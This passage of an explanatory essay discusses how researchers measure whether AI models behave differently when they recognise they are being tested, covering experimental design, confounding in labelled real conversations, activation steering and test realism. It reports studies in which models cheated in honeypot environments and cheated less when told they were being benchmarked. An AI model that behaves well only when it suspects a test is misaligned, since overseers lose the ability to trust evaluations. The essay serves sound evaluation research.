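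The evaluator should run each request many times and add the signs to a random half of the runs. About 330 runs in each cell would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the top row. The bottom row would need about 15,600 per cell because failures are rarer there. The evaluator can do this without involving any users by adding the signs to a copy of a logged conversation and replaying it.

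peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something close to the top row. The experiment used a honeypot, a constructed situation that tempts a model to cheat, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

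peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The honeypot may also have contained other signs of a test, so 34% isn't necessarily the rate for a model that suspects nothing. And a line about measuring behaviour might remind a model to behave well whether or not it changes the model's beliefs about being tested.

Rewording a request can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to whether the request looks like a test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) therefore presents each task as an evaluation, as live deployment and in neutral terms, and uses paraphrases to measure how much wording alone changes the answers. Of the model families tested in its pilot, only OLMo-3-Instruct refused more often when tasks were presented as evaluations than as live deployment. The matched base model, which lacked the instruction training,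 showed the opposite pattern.

Some changes in framing also change what is being asked. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when requests were framed as hypothetical. But a hypothetical question about a crime may be less harmful than a practical one, so a model could reasonably answer it more often even if it never considered whether it was being tested.

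Adding signs also doesn't guarantee recognition, and leaving them out doesn't prevent it. Suppose the signs raise the share of runs in which the model recognises a test from 30% to 80%, and failures fall from 20% to 16%. Treating the signs as an instrument, like server load in the earlier example, gives an effect of recognition of

−4 ÷ 0.5 = −8 percentage points.

As with any instrumental variable, signs that a scenario is a test must affect the model's behaviour only by changing whether the model recognises the test. Estimating the effect of recognition also requires a reliable way to measure it, and the model's written reasoning alone is not reliable enough.

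Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can strengthen or weaken the patterns associated with tests without changing the text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem did this, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. The intervention can also disturb other things those patterns represent, so it needs controls too.

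### Real conversations that look like tests

An easier approach would be to compare the 5.38% of real conversations that the detector labelled as tests with the rest. But this comparison would still be confounded by what people were using the model for. Williams and colleagues observed that the labelled conversations came largely from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

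Suppose recognising a test has no effect on the model's behaviour, and the model fails in 0.1% of school assignments and 0.5% of other conversations. If assignments make up 80% of the labelled conversations and 5% of the rest, the failure rate will be 0.18% in the labelled conversations and 0.48% in the rest. The model will seem to behave much better when it suspects a test. If most of the labelled conversations came from people trying to provoke the model instead, it might seem to behave worse.

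The model's behaviour can also affect the label, because the detector reads the whole transcript, including the model's response. A refusal may make a conversation look more like a safety test. Labelled conversations would then contain more refusals even if recognition had caused none of them. Showing the detector only the text before the response would solve this problem, but it would not account for differences between users and tasks.

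Comparing repeated runs of one prompt removes those differences, but the runs may differ in other ways. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found less bias in runs where the model mentioned a test. More careful reasoning in those runs might have produced both the remark and the fairer answer. The study also added a note about testing to every prompt, which avoids this problem because the experimenter decides where the note appears. The bias changed, which the study treats as evidence that hidden recognition did not cause the original bias, since a model that had already recognised the test should not have reacted to the note.

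Evaluators sometimes remove the transcripts that mention a test and repeat the analysis. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this and found that its main comparison barely changed. It still warns that the judge may have made mistakes and that the filter may have introduced selection effects.

### When the situation itself looks like a test

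A developer who only wants to know how often users receive harmful answers can avoid much of this difficulty. If a model mistakes a student's homework for an evaluation and answers differently, the student still receives that answer. The failure rate in real use includes the effect of such mistakes, so the developer doesn't need to measure that effect separately.

However, the argument's conclusion is about how models behave when the consequences are real, and the most serious consequences may come from situations that are rare in real use. A sample of ordinary use might not contain a single dangerous situation, while an evaluator can construct a hundred in an afternoon. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks, and replay for the range of risks that users commonly meet.

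A model may also take a dangerous situation as a sign of a test. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real conversations gives an agent an opportunity to do serious damage, and the agent takes every one of them for a test. These cases would contribute only 0.01 percentage points to the 5.38% that the detector labelled. Awareness can therefore be low across all traffic but high in the conversations that a safety team cares about most. The Codex sessions in Hsu and Arnesen's study suggest that this could happen. These were real cases that resembled the test about warnings, and models mentioned being tested in them far more often than GPT-5.2 did in ordinary chat. But the models and products also differed, so the kind of situation may explain only part of the gap.

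The most useful missing figure is the one for dangerous requests that show no signs of being a test. Researchers are trying to obtain it by making constructed tests more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real agent sessions and continues them in an audit. A judge compares each audit with a real session and picks the one that seems real. A third of the real sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't rely on misbehaviour alone to identify an audit. The researchers also score the original session the same way, to see whether continuing it made it less convincing.

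*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cuts each transcript just before the model first mentions a test, so that the remark can't influence the judge's choice, but the scores still depend on the judge. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool results can show a model that it is in a simulation, even one built from real conversations.

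Monitoring all real use, instead of a sample, can capture rare situations without anyone having to invent them. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors all tool-using activity in the external deployment for misalignment. Such monitoring can find a failure only after it has happened to a user, and only if the monitor recognises it.
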